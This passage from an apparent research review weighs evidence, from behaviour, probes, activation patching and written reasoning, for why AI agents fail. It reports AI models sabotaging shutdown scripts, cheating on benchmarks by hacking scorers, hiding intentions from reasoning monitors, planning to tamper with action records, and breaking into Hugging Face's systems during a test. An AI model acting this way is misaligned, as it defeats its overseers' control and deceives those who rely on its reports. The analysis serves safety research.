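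To separate those explanations, the researchers make the two colours easier to tell apart and confirm in a separate test that the agent can distinguish them. The agent still walks to the red box. We might give this behaviour a probability of 0.5 under malfunction (since some habits would survive the change), 0.1 under mistaken pursuit and 0.8 under another goal. The updated probabilities of the three explanations are then 0.03, 0.08 and 0.89. The other-goal explanation is now slightly more probable than in the first table, and this time the increase comes from two new experiments instead of a restatement of the behaviour.

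The last of those experiments was purely behavioural. Internal evidence has no special status in the rule, and a well-chosen new situation can be more informative than another probe. Arghal and colleagues tested their language-model agent after mirroring, rotating or transposing its grids, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to its performance. This is evidence against habits tied to a direction, such as drifting right, because a habit that helped in the original grid would hurt in the mirrored one. It is much weaker evidence about what the agent would do if it met a new kind of object, since all of these grids pose essentially the same problem.

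For each new experiment, the second factor in the rule has to take account of all the evidence already counted. A second mirrored grid is less informative than the first because we already expect the same result under every explanation that survived the first.

### Joint models of brains and behaviour

Neuroscientists have developed fairly detailed methods for combining measurements of a system's internal activity and its behaviour. Turner, Forstmann and colleagues (2013), in *A Bayesian framework for simultaneously modeling neural and behavioral data*, treat the two as separate measurements of the same mental process. Researchers had usually fitted a model to people's behaviour and then looked for correlations with their brain data. With that approach, the brain data can support or undermine the model but can't improve its estimates.

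The joint model describes each person *j* with two sets of parameters. The set θⱼ determines their behaviour *Bⱼ* (for example, how fast they gather evidence for a decision), and δⱼ determines their brain data *Nⱼ*. A third set, Ω, describes how the first two vary and correlate across the whole group. The probability of all the parameters, given the data, is proportional to

p(Ω) × Πⱼ [ p(θⱼ, δⱼ | Ω) × p(Bⱼ | θⱼ) × p(Nⱼ | δⱼ) ]

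where Π means that we multiply the terms for all the people together. Each person's behaviour and brain data enter exactly once. The model can multiply them because it assumes that, once we know a person's parameters, their behaviour tells us nothing more about their brain data. Whatever connects the two has to go through the correlation between θ and δ, which the model learns from the group.

Turner and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. The brain data were the strengths of certain connections between two brain regions. Their correlations with the behavioural parameters were weak. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.836 that people with stronger connections gather evidence for the correct answer faster. Positive and negative correlations were equally likely under the model's prior, so the data favoured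 a positive one by only about 5 to 1.

The connections were still useful when there was no behavioural data. The researchers removed all the behavioural data for two people, one with strong connections and one with weak ones. The joint model correctly predicted that the first would answer faster and more accurately, whereas a model without brain data made the same prediction for both. When the researchers removed only half of each person's behavioural data, the two models' predictions were nearly identical, so indirect evidence about behaviour adds little once the behaviour itself is available.

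Such a calculation should include measurement error. Stevenson, Miletić and Forstmann (2026) explain in *Building bridges between brain and behavior* that researchers who estimate brain and behavioural parameters separately and then correlate them are treating both estimates as free of error. As a result, the correlation comes out too close to zero, and the researchers are too confident in it. The calculation should include a probe's errors for the same reason, although ignoring them in the red-box example made the evidence look stronger than it was.

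The comparison with networks has two limits. A brain scan measures connections without using the person's answers, but a probe has often been trained on the same actions it is supposed to explain. Turner and colleagues could therefore assume that their two kinds of data were separate measurements, while researchers using a probe may not be able to. These researchers may also have nothing like Ω, because learning how internal findings are related to goals would require many comparable networks whose goals were already known, and a network that fails may be the only one of its kind.

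Researchers in the brain studies also estimated quantities within one agreed account of how people decide, such as how fast a person gathers evidence. They didn't investigate what the people were trying to achieve. Turner and colleagues suggest, but don't attempt, comparing rival theories by how well each joint model fits all the data, which is closer to choosing between explanations of a failure. Networks are much easier to study in other respects. Stevenson and colleagues note that brain scans are usually too slow to link with single decisions, so researchers compare people with one another. In a network, researchers can read every activation at the moment of each action and rerun the same episode with one number changed.

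### Correlation and mechanism in medicine

Philosophers of medicine have debated a related question about how to show that one thing causes another. Russo and Williamson (2007) argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that causal claims in medicine need two kinds of evidence. To establish that a drug works, for example, researchers need to show both that patients who take it tend to do better and that there is a mechanism by which it could help them.

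We look for a mechanism because a correlation can have many explanations. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, which discusses the theory that grew out of Russo and Williamson's thesis, lists several. Patients who take a drug may have been healthier to begin with, or the researchers may have tested many associations and found one by chance. Two things can also be correlated because they are connected by meaning or logic, with no cause involved. The last two explanations have close counterparts in work on networks. Searching 12 layers for a plan tests many associations, and a probe that restates the agent's actions agrees with them because both describe the same thing.

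Critics object to the thesis on different grounds. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes a "mechanistic stance", on which researchers may infer a cause only once they have identified the mechanism, and rejects it as a method. It contrasts this with a "black box stance", on which epidemiologists can and should infer causes without worrying about mechanisms. *How Probabilistic Causation Can Account for the Use of Mechanistic Evidence* (2009) replies to a different part of Russo and Williamson's argument, their claim that theories which define causes through probabilities can't account for the use of mechanisms. The paper argues that one such theory, by the philosopher Ronald Giere, can, but agrees that several others can't.

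Another objection is that mechanisms can be too complex to support predictions. According to *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, the philosopher Miriam Solomon uses the example of cystic fibrosis, where learning more about the mechanisms made it harder to argue from them that a treatment would work. The paper replies that this shows at most that reasoning from mechanisms alone fails. Evidence of a mechanism may still help when researchers combine it with evidence from clinical studies.

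In the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela's look-ahead alone was a poor guide to its moves. But it helped researchers explain Leela's mistakes when they combined it with a record of the moves Leela played.

The joint-likelihood rule doesn't always require both kinds of evidence. Moving the red box to the other side of the grid favoured a red-seeker over an agent that keeps right by about 83,500 to 1, without any internal evidence. But further tests of the same kind stop helping when the remaining explanations predict the same behaviour. A different kind of evidence may then separate them, so having both is a good policy in difficult cases.

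The medical debate concerns an easier problem in one respect. Once doctors know that a drug lowers blood pressure and how, they have established the causal claim. But if researchers show that a plan caused the agent to walk to the red box, and trace every step from the plan to the action, they still have to find out why the plan ended at the red box.

The two kinds of evidence are harder to separate in neural networks than in medicine. A clinical trial can show that a drug works without revealing how, while evidence of how it might act can come from laboratory work that does not show whether patients benefit. But when researchers edit an agent's plan and its behaviour changes, the same experiment shows that the plan affects behaviour and identifies part of the mechanism. Treating that result as two independent pieces of evidence would count it twice.

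## Experiments that examine behaviour and internals in the same system

The red-box calculations used invented probabilities, but a few experiments have collected both behavioural and internal evidence from the same real system. In the one closest to the red-box example, which also uses an agent on a grid, Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square. They tested whether its wrong turns made sense given its apparent beliefs about the grid.

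At each turn, the model received the whole current grid as text, with one token per cell, reasoned briefly and chose one step. The grids measured 7 to 15 cells a side, and their wall density ranged from 0 (an empty room) to 1 (a maze without loops). The researchers made ten random grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

The researchers had also tried hiding parts of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B then retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking behaved in much the same way but didn't walk into walls. When the whole grid is visible, poor memory and poor exploration can't explain a wrong turn, and researchers can calculate the best steps exactly.

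### Accuracy and useless keys

The agent took an optimal step 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. This rate varied more with wall density, from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. We would expect an agent that is trying to reach the goal with limited skill to do worse on harder grids, but most faulty mechanisms would too. The agent performed equally well on mirrored and rotated grids, as described earlier, but this rules out only habits tied to a direction.

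In another set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key and open a locked door to reach the goal, which it did in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still sometimes went after the now useless key, as described earlier. A third layout had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, and the agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same layout without a key (71.4% of runs against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

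Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The attraction to keys could also come from their prompt, where they explained that keys open doors and stressed that the agent must fetch the key before it can open one. If the agent took this as a hint that a door was ahead, it was pursuing the intended goal with a false belief. Removing that part of the prompt would test this, since an attraction learned in training should remain.

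### Reading the agent's map

To find out how the agent represented a grid, the researchers saved its activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to classify a cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor from these activations and the cell's coordinates. Applying the probe to every cell produces what they call a cognitive map.

The maps were right for about 70% of cells, and for 75.7% on 11×11 grids. They came from a probe that was a small network with 1,024 hidden units, because a linear probe was right for only 39.1% of cells on the 11×11 grids. The network placed walls less reliably than the goal or the agent. It rarely missed either of those, but it often also marked several neighbouring cells. Its best single prediction for either location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

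For each step, Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves twice, once on the real grid and once on the decoded map. Suppose the goal is straight ahead and the agent steps left. The step is wrong on the real grid, but correct on the decoded map if that map places the goal to the left. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. In the terms used here, those failures would be mistaken pursuit.

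### How many errors would match by luck?

A wrong map can make a wrong step look right by accident. If a map is random and only one of the four steps is best on it, that step will match a given error 25% of the time. In open space, a goal diagonal to the agent makes two steps equally good, which raises the chance to 50%. In a corridor, the agent can only go forward or back, so a randomly placed goal would also match about half of its errors.

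We can use these figures to correct the result. Let *r* be the share of errors that were right on the decoded map, and *c* the chance that an unrelated error matches by luck. If a share *s* of the errors really followed the map, then *r* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, and therefore

s = (r − c) / (1 − c)

With this correction, the average of 57.9% becomes 44% if *c* is 25% and 16% if *c* is 50%. The table shows the same correction at each wall density but omits empty rooms, where the agent made no errors.

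| Wall density | Steps right on real grid | Steps right on decoded map | Errors right on decoded map | Corrected, *c* = 25% | Corrected, *c* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% | 85% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% | 77% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% | 30% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% | 17% | 0% |

Luck can't account for the result on sparse grids, but it might in dense mazes, where the agent makes most of its errors. The correction may be too large, however, because the decoded maps are far from random. The best step on a mostly accurate map is usually also the best step on the real grid, so such a map would match fewer of the agent's errors by luck than a random one would. The best comparison would use maps with as many mistakes as the decoded ones but in random places. Arghal and colleagues don't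 report such a baseline.

They do report the reverse calculation. On the smallest grids (7×7), 86.6% of the steps that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. On the largest (15×15), 61.1% were. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives a rough idea of which map better predicts the agent's step when the step is right on only one of them. In every 100 steps on the smallest grids, about 9 were right only on the real grid and about 1 only on the decoded map. On the largest grids, about 13 were right only on the real grid and about 13 only on the decoded map.

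If the decoded map showed what the agent believed, it should predict the agent's steps better than the real grid does. It did so only at a density of 0.4, and only slightly. Over all grid sizes, 86.9% of steps were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. On small grids, most of the disagreements are therefore probably errors by the probe rather than false beliefs of the agent. On large grids, the decoded map may capture some of the agent's real mistakes, but it predicts steps no better than the real grid does.

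Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to choosing a single location for the agent and another for the goal from blurred decoded maps. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate locations, the maps predicted the agent's steps better than the real grid did. But with more candidates, more steps count as correct whatever the agent believes, so this comparison also needs a baseline with randomly placed candidates.

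The design also helps separate errors caused by false beliefs from errors caused by noise. Before the model starts reasoning, its activations depend only on the prompt, so the same grid with the agent on the same square always produces the same map. The reasoning itself involves some randomness, so the model may take different steps from that square in different runs. A false belief is a plausible cause if the model goes the wrong way every time, but if it does so in only three runs out of ten, the map can't explain the difference because it is the same in all ten. The agent's choices varied more on larger and denser grids, which suggests that noise causes more of the errors there.

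The probe learned from real grids rather than from the agent's actions, which avoids the most direct form of double counting, but a subtler form is possible. The agent usually steps toward the goal, so any information in the activations about its next step is also information about where the goal is. If the probe used that information, it would tend to place the goal in the direction the agent was about to move, and a wrong choice of step would look like a false belief about the goal's location.

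### Whether the agent uses the map

To test whether the agent's actions depend on these activations, the researchers used activation patching on 7×7 grids. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no step was best in both, and kept the pairs where the agent chose well in each. Then they copied activations from one run into the other. Patching one layer at a time did not change the action in any of 456 attempts, including attempts on the tokens from which they had decoded the maps and on the tokens of the grid.

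Patching all layers at once changed the action, but only at the grid tokens or just before the answer. Patching the grid tokens is close to editing the prompt, and just before the answer the model has finished reasoning and usually settled on a move. Neither result shows that the model uses the map found at the end of the prompt. The model can still attend to the grid while it reasons, so its later computation may not depend on that map. Arghal and colleagues interpret the failure of single-layer patching as a sign that the information is spread over many layers, which is also possible. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link.

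They also looked for plans, using a larger probe that predicted the next ten steps from the activations all at once. A probe that predicted one step at a time could have built a sensible route from its own earlier guesses. The best version predicted the next step correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% from activations before. The highest rate for predicting all of the first five steps correctly was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning.

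Random guessing would get one step right 25% of the time and all five right about 0.1% of the time. But routes often run straight, so a probe that picked one direction and repeated it would also beat 0.1%. The one-step result is weak evidence of planning because it comes from a point where the model has normally just selected that step. The five-step result might understate what the model plans, since the agent selects its route again at every step and may not follow the one it first planned. The activations do contain some information about later steps, but this experiment can't show whether that information affects the agent's actions.

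The design is well suited to separating malfunction from mistaken pursuit, because an error that fits a false belief is less likely to be noise. The evidence for mistaken pursuit is fairly good on sparse grids and inconclusive in dense mazes. The design can't separate mistaken pursuit from pursuit of another goal, because the researchers calculated the best steps for the same goal on both maps. They could also calculate the best routes to other objects. The grids with useless keys would be the obvious place to do this, but the probe had no category for keys or doors, so the internal evidence doesn't help explain why the agent went to them.

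### A maze network with two destinations

To separate two goals, researchers need a system that sometimes has to choose between them. Langosco and colleagues had trained one in the study that introduced goal misgeneralisation. Their network has 3.5 million weights, takes an image of a maze as input, and was trained to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

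Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, such as the distance between the cheese and the corner, so the choice is not purely random. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for path length. This is odd for a planner, which should choose based on path length, and suggests that nearby cheese attracts the network even when there are walls in between.

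About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels (out of 128) with strong activations at the position of the cheese. To test what these channels do, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The network's preferred step where the routes diverge changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

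They then set a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, to a high value. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They couldn't send it everywhere, and places far from its usual route to the corner were harder to send it to. In mazes of 13×13 squares, the network gave each step on the way to the chosen square an average probability of about 0.65. Editing all 11 channels raised this to about 0.70. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

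In another experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activations, the network became much less likely to turn toward the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. They computed a similar difference for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the network further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. They could also apply both changes at once, weakening the pull of the cheese and strengthening the pull of the corner.

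Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal, but the edits are also consistent with the weaker claim that the channels mark where the cheese is. In that case, activating a channel somewhere else gives the network false information about the cheese's location, and the network then pursues its usual goal in the wrong place. Mini and colleagues also found that removing the cheese direction often has the same effect as keeping the network from seeing the cheese. These experiments change where the network goes, as an edit to the target channels of the Sokoban network might, but they don't replace the aim of reaching cheese with another aim.

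The network's internals help to explain why it goes past the cheese to the corner in some mazes. It may fail to detect the cheese, or the corner may influence its moves more strongly than the cheese does. Researchers could check whether the cheese channels are active in those mazes. If they are, a simple failure to detect the cheese becomes much less likely. The experiments already show that the network doesn't have to detect cheese in the corner to head there, because it still does so when the researchers suppress the cheese signal.

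This favours a second goal over mistaken pursuit, but the behaviour could still be a habit. The network always starts at the bottom left, so it may have learned to prefer steps up and to the right whenever the maze allows them. As in CoinRun, a maze where the route to the corner begins with a detour away from it would help to distinguish this habit from a goal. The study shows that researchers can redirect a network, but it doesn't show that the network plans, because it didn't test whether the network compares routes.

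### Audits of models with a hidden objective

In the maze experiment, researchers had to infer the network's goal. Other experiments start with a known objective. One group trains a model to have an unwanted objective and conceal it, and a second group tries to find the objective without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a language model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

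Four attempts are too few to compare methods, and people can play such a game only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic therefore reran the game with AI systems as the auditors, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). An auditor could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its features. Working alone, it found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. When many auditors worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

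Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to the auditors' success. In one published example, the auditor noticed from the model's internals that it might recommend bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. However, Anthropic had used this auditing game to develop the auditors, so the results may not carry over to other models.

For the larger test, in 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all of them not to confess, some with a milder method and some with a stricter one. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set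 of tools and could submit ten guesses, only one of which had to be right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tools also used only behaviour. One had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that used the target's internals did less well. The table shows their average effect on the success rate, compared with conversation alone.

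| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| From conversations | Milder | about +1 |
| From documents | Stricter | −3.5 |
| From conversations | Stricter | −3.8 |

Some clear successes don't show up in the averages. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For the easiest of these models, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which features were active. Features for AI governance and regulation led it to ask the right questions. An "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe activations in words, raised the figure to 14. But two of the tools that used only behaviour each raised it to 15, so the internal evidence helped but wasn't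 necessary.

In other cases, the auditor failed to use the available evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test results. Its active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Steering a model toward honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads. Such confessions therefore can't be treated as direct readings of a model's goals.

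These results don't show that internal evidence is generally less informative than behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used one fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor, and a better investigator might learn more from the same features. They also cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which behaviour alone was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models. But training a model for one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces inside it, so internal tools could do worse on an objective that arose gradually in ordinary training.

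Audits work well for distinguishing unintended tendencies from one another, which neither the grid nor the maze experiment attempted on this scale. They are less informative about whether a tendency is a goal. One of the 14 behaviours is becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation, which could easily be a habit. Another is making users emotionally attached, which sounds more like a goal, since a model could pursue it in many ways. An auditor gets the same credit for correctly describing either behaviour. To find out whether the second is a goal, researchers would have to block the model's usual way of creating attachment and see whether it tries another.

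The auditors in these games also knew that there was something to find, whereas someone investigating a real failure has to consider that the model may just be erratic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, allowed for this by mixing three models trained to sabotage their developer with two that were only somewhat unreliable. A human auditor, working from an automated auditor's transcripts of the models' behaviour, correctly classified all five. Average scores for bad behaviour did not separate two of the saboteurs from the unreliable models, so the auditor had to read individual transcripts to tell them apart. In some of these, the model had stated its intention to sabotage, which is much easier to interpret than a feature or a wrong turn, and none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what it was doing.

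## How failures of language-model agents have been explained

In those audits, the researchers knew what they had trained each model to do, so they could check the auditors' answers. When an ordinary model misbehaves, investigators have no known answer to check against, so they have to compare explanations using the available evidence. In the best-documented cases, most of that evidence has come from the models' actions and written reasoning.

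### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine they were running on. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when the researchers had told it in advance to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation is that o3 had an unintended goal of survival.

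In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), the interpretability researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a simpler explanation, that the models had conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which took priority. In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch problems one at a time with a command and submit all its answers at the end. When it fetched the third problem, it received a message that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown. If it allowed the shutdown, it could not submit its answers.

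They ran 1,000 episodes for each set of instructions and counted Gemini as compliant only if it used the command on its next turn. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as a failure, so a model that saved its work before complying would fail this test but pass Palisade's.

| Instructions and situation | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
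| Statement that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a threat to wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not resist in the last three situations either, in smaller samples of 500.

The researchers chose the third set of instructions after reading Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever it failed to comply despite the warning, it had written that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. The new instructions also told it to keep using the command, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Clearing up that misunderstanding may therefore account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

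The last row is the best evidence against a strong survival drive, which would give a model a reason to resist whether or not it had finished its work. If Gemini resisted in even 0.3% of such episodes, the chance of 1,000 compliant episodes in a row would be only about 5%. The threat to wipe the model is less informative, because Gemini may not have treated it as real. In 89% of the episodes where it failed to comply despite the warning, it raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

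Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. They allow that the models may have a mild preference for survival, which this environment is too noisy to measure. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the second row, where the instructions said that the model must comply and it still did something else 16% of the time.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* describes a similar test with a different result. OpenAI's reasoning models often disabled the shutdown script even under the clearest prompt, which told them to prioritise allowing the shutdown over "literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the ones they had written. They see this as more evidence that small changes in wording matter a great deal. That sensitivity to wording counts against a robust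 survival drive, but Palisade's prompt was clear, which suggests that unclear priorities are only part of the explanation.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later paper from Palisade, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. Neither a survival drive nor confusion about priorities obviously predicts this.

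A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that they had missed the point about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. The commenter thought the models recognised that staying on would help them finish their task, but cared more about explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that this explanation requires only a narrow form of the idea, in which a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop its current task. He saw no evidence in this case that training had given the models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter answered that the narrow form is what worries him, because a model that thinks harder will apply the same reasoning to more tasks.

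The two sides largely agree about what happened in these episodes. A model that disables the shutdown script to submit its maths answers is pursuing a goal the user gave it but misjudging what the user wants most, so this is a case of mistaken pursuit. They disagree about how future models will behave. The Google DeepMind team specialises in interpretability, but it reached its conclusion by changing the instructions and reading the model's reasoning, and reported no evidence from activations.

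### Anecdotes and simpler explanations

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, had warned more generally against reading goals into striking examples. They compare research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and observers treated this as a sign of real language without asking how often such combinations would turn up by chance.

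The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. Nim might simply have learned that signing almost at random for long enough produced a treat. If so, his signing was a habit that happened to work, like the grid-world agent's habit of keeping to the right.

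Summerfield and colleagues argue that much scheming research has similar faults, including a reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions and unwarranted mentalistic language. In one experiment they review, researchers prompted a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" before giving it the chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that disables the mechanism may just be following that instruction.

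One well-documented example can prove that a behaviour is possible, which is important to know before giving an agent access to real systems. Summerfield and colleagues accept that publishing preliminary findings early can be useful, and they don't dismiss the risk. But an example can't show why the behaviour occurred. The shutdown experiment could provide evidence about the cause because it included a control condition and tested a simpler explanation that might have failed.

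### What written reasoning adds

A model that renames a shutdown script might be protecting itself or its unsubmitted answers. The action is the same in both cases, but Gemini's written reasoning mentioned the answers. Written reasoning can therefore help distinguish between explanations when the actions fit both.

A model's written reasoning falls between behavioural and internal evidence. Training can shape it like any other text the model outputs. But the model writes it before acting and can then draw on it, so it may also be one of the causes of the action. Anthropic found signs of such an effect while preparing the system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue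 many times from that point. The model was generally less likely to take the destructive step if it reasoned first.

A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a test question. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but in only 20–30% of cases did they mention relying on the hint in their written reasoning. Some researchers have interpreted such omissions as attempts to deceive, but the omissions could also arise because the written reasoning isn't a complete record of the computation.

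Suppose a model mentions a hint 25% of the time when it has used it and never when it hasn't. If we start with even odds that it used the hint, finding no mention lowers the probability only from 50% to 43%, while finding a mention would show that it did. Written reasoning is thus much better evidence for the motives it mentions than against those it leaves out. Even an explicit statement can be wrong, though, as when the models steered toward honesty made false confessions.

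Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports a more recent example of a model's output leaving out something found in its activations. Researchers looked in the activations for signs that the model represented its situation as a test. After excluding scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring, they found such signs in 7.6% of turns, and in most of those the model's output didn't mention being tested. Rates were particularly high in some scenarios, including those that tested self-preservation in the face of shutdown. This makes shutdown experiments harder to interpret, because recognition of a test might partly explain a model's behaviour, good or bad, even when its output doesn't mention the test.

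Training can make omissions from a model's reasoning more common. Summerfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that when developers monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, the models learned to leave their intentions out of it.

Investigators nevertheless rely heavily on models' written reasoning. *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this reasoning to catalogue cases in which models cheated on tests. METR concluded that the models knew users didn't want them to cheat. A year later, METR used the same kind of evidence to investigate a much more serious failure.

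### The motive for the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI initially reported that they did it to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed to have done it mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

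Three investigators, including one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To study motives, they had AI systems label every reason given by the 100 agents that joined during the hour when the most agents joined.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
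|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so these counts can't show which motive mattered more. The AI systems therefore also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the labels carefully.

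The labels may also describe the agents' motives too charitably. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, assigned them, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Other copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the labels also supports METR's conclusion. Many of the agents were correctly confident that their task was impossible to solve in the intended way, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution. They had also worked out how to calculate the "flag", a piece of data that proves success. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating, so they needed to know how the scorer worked more than they needed another copy of the flag.

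That belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts. The agents could have passed by submitting the flag they had calculated. The false belief helps explain why they went as far as attacking Hugging Face, but not why they tried to cheat. The instructions said that only the specified vulnerability counted, and agents often wrote that their actions were unintended. METR found no case where an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. The cheating is therefore hard to explain as confusion about what the user wanted, unlike the shutdown episodes.

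Of the three explanations, pursuit of an unintended goal fits best, and the obvious candidate for that goal is passing the test by any means. But some of the behaviour doesn't fit it. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others, although some of them thought they were already certain to fail. Others joined whatever the group was doing without much deliberation, which looks more like a habit. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

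METR could reasonably give some weight to the agents' reasoning because the agents seem to have made little effort to disguise it. At least 20% expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in tampering with their reasoning, even though it contained plain statements that they were cheating. In the cases METR saw, they planned the tampering to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

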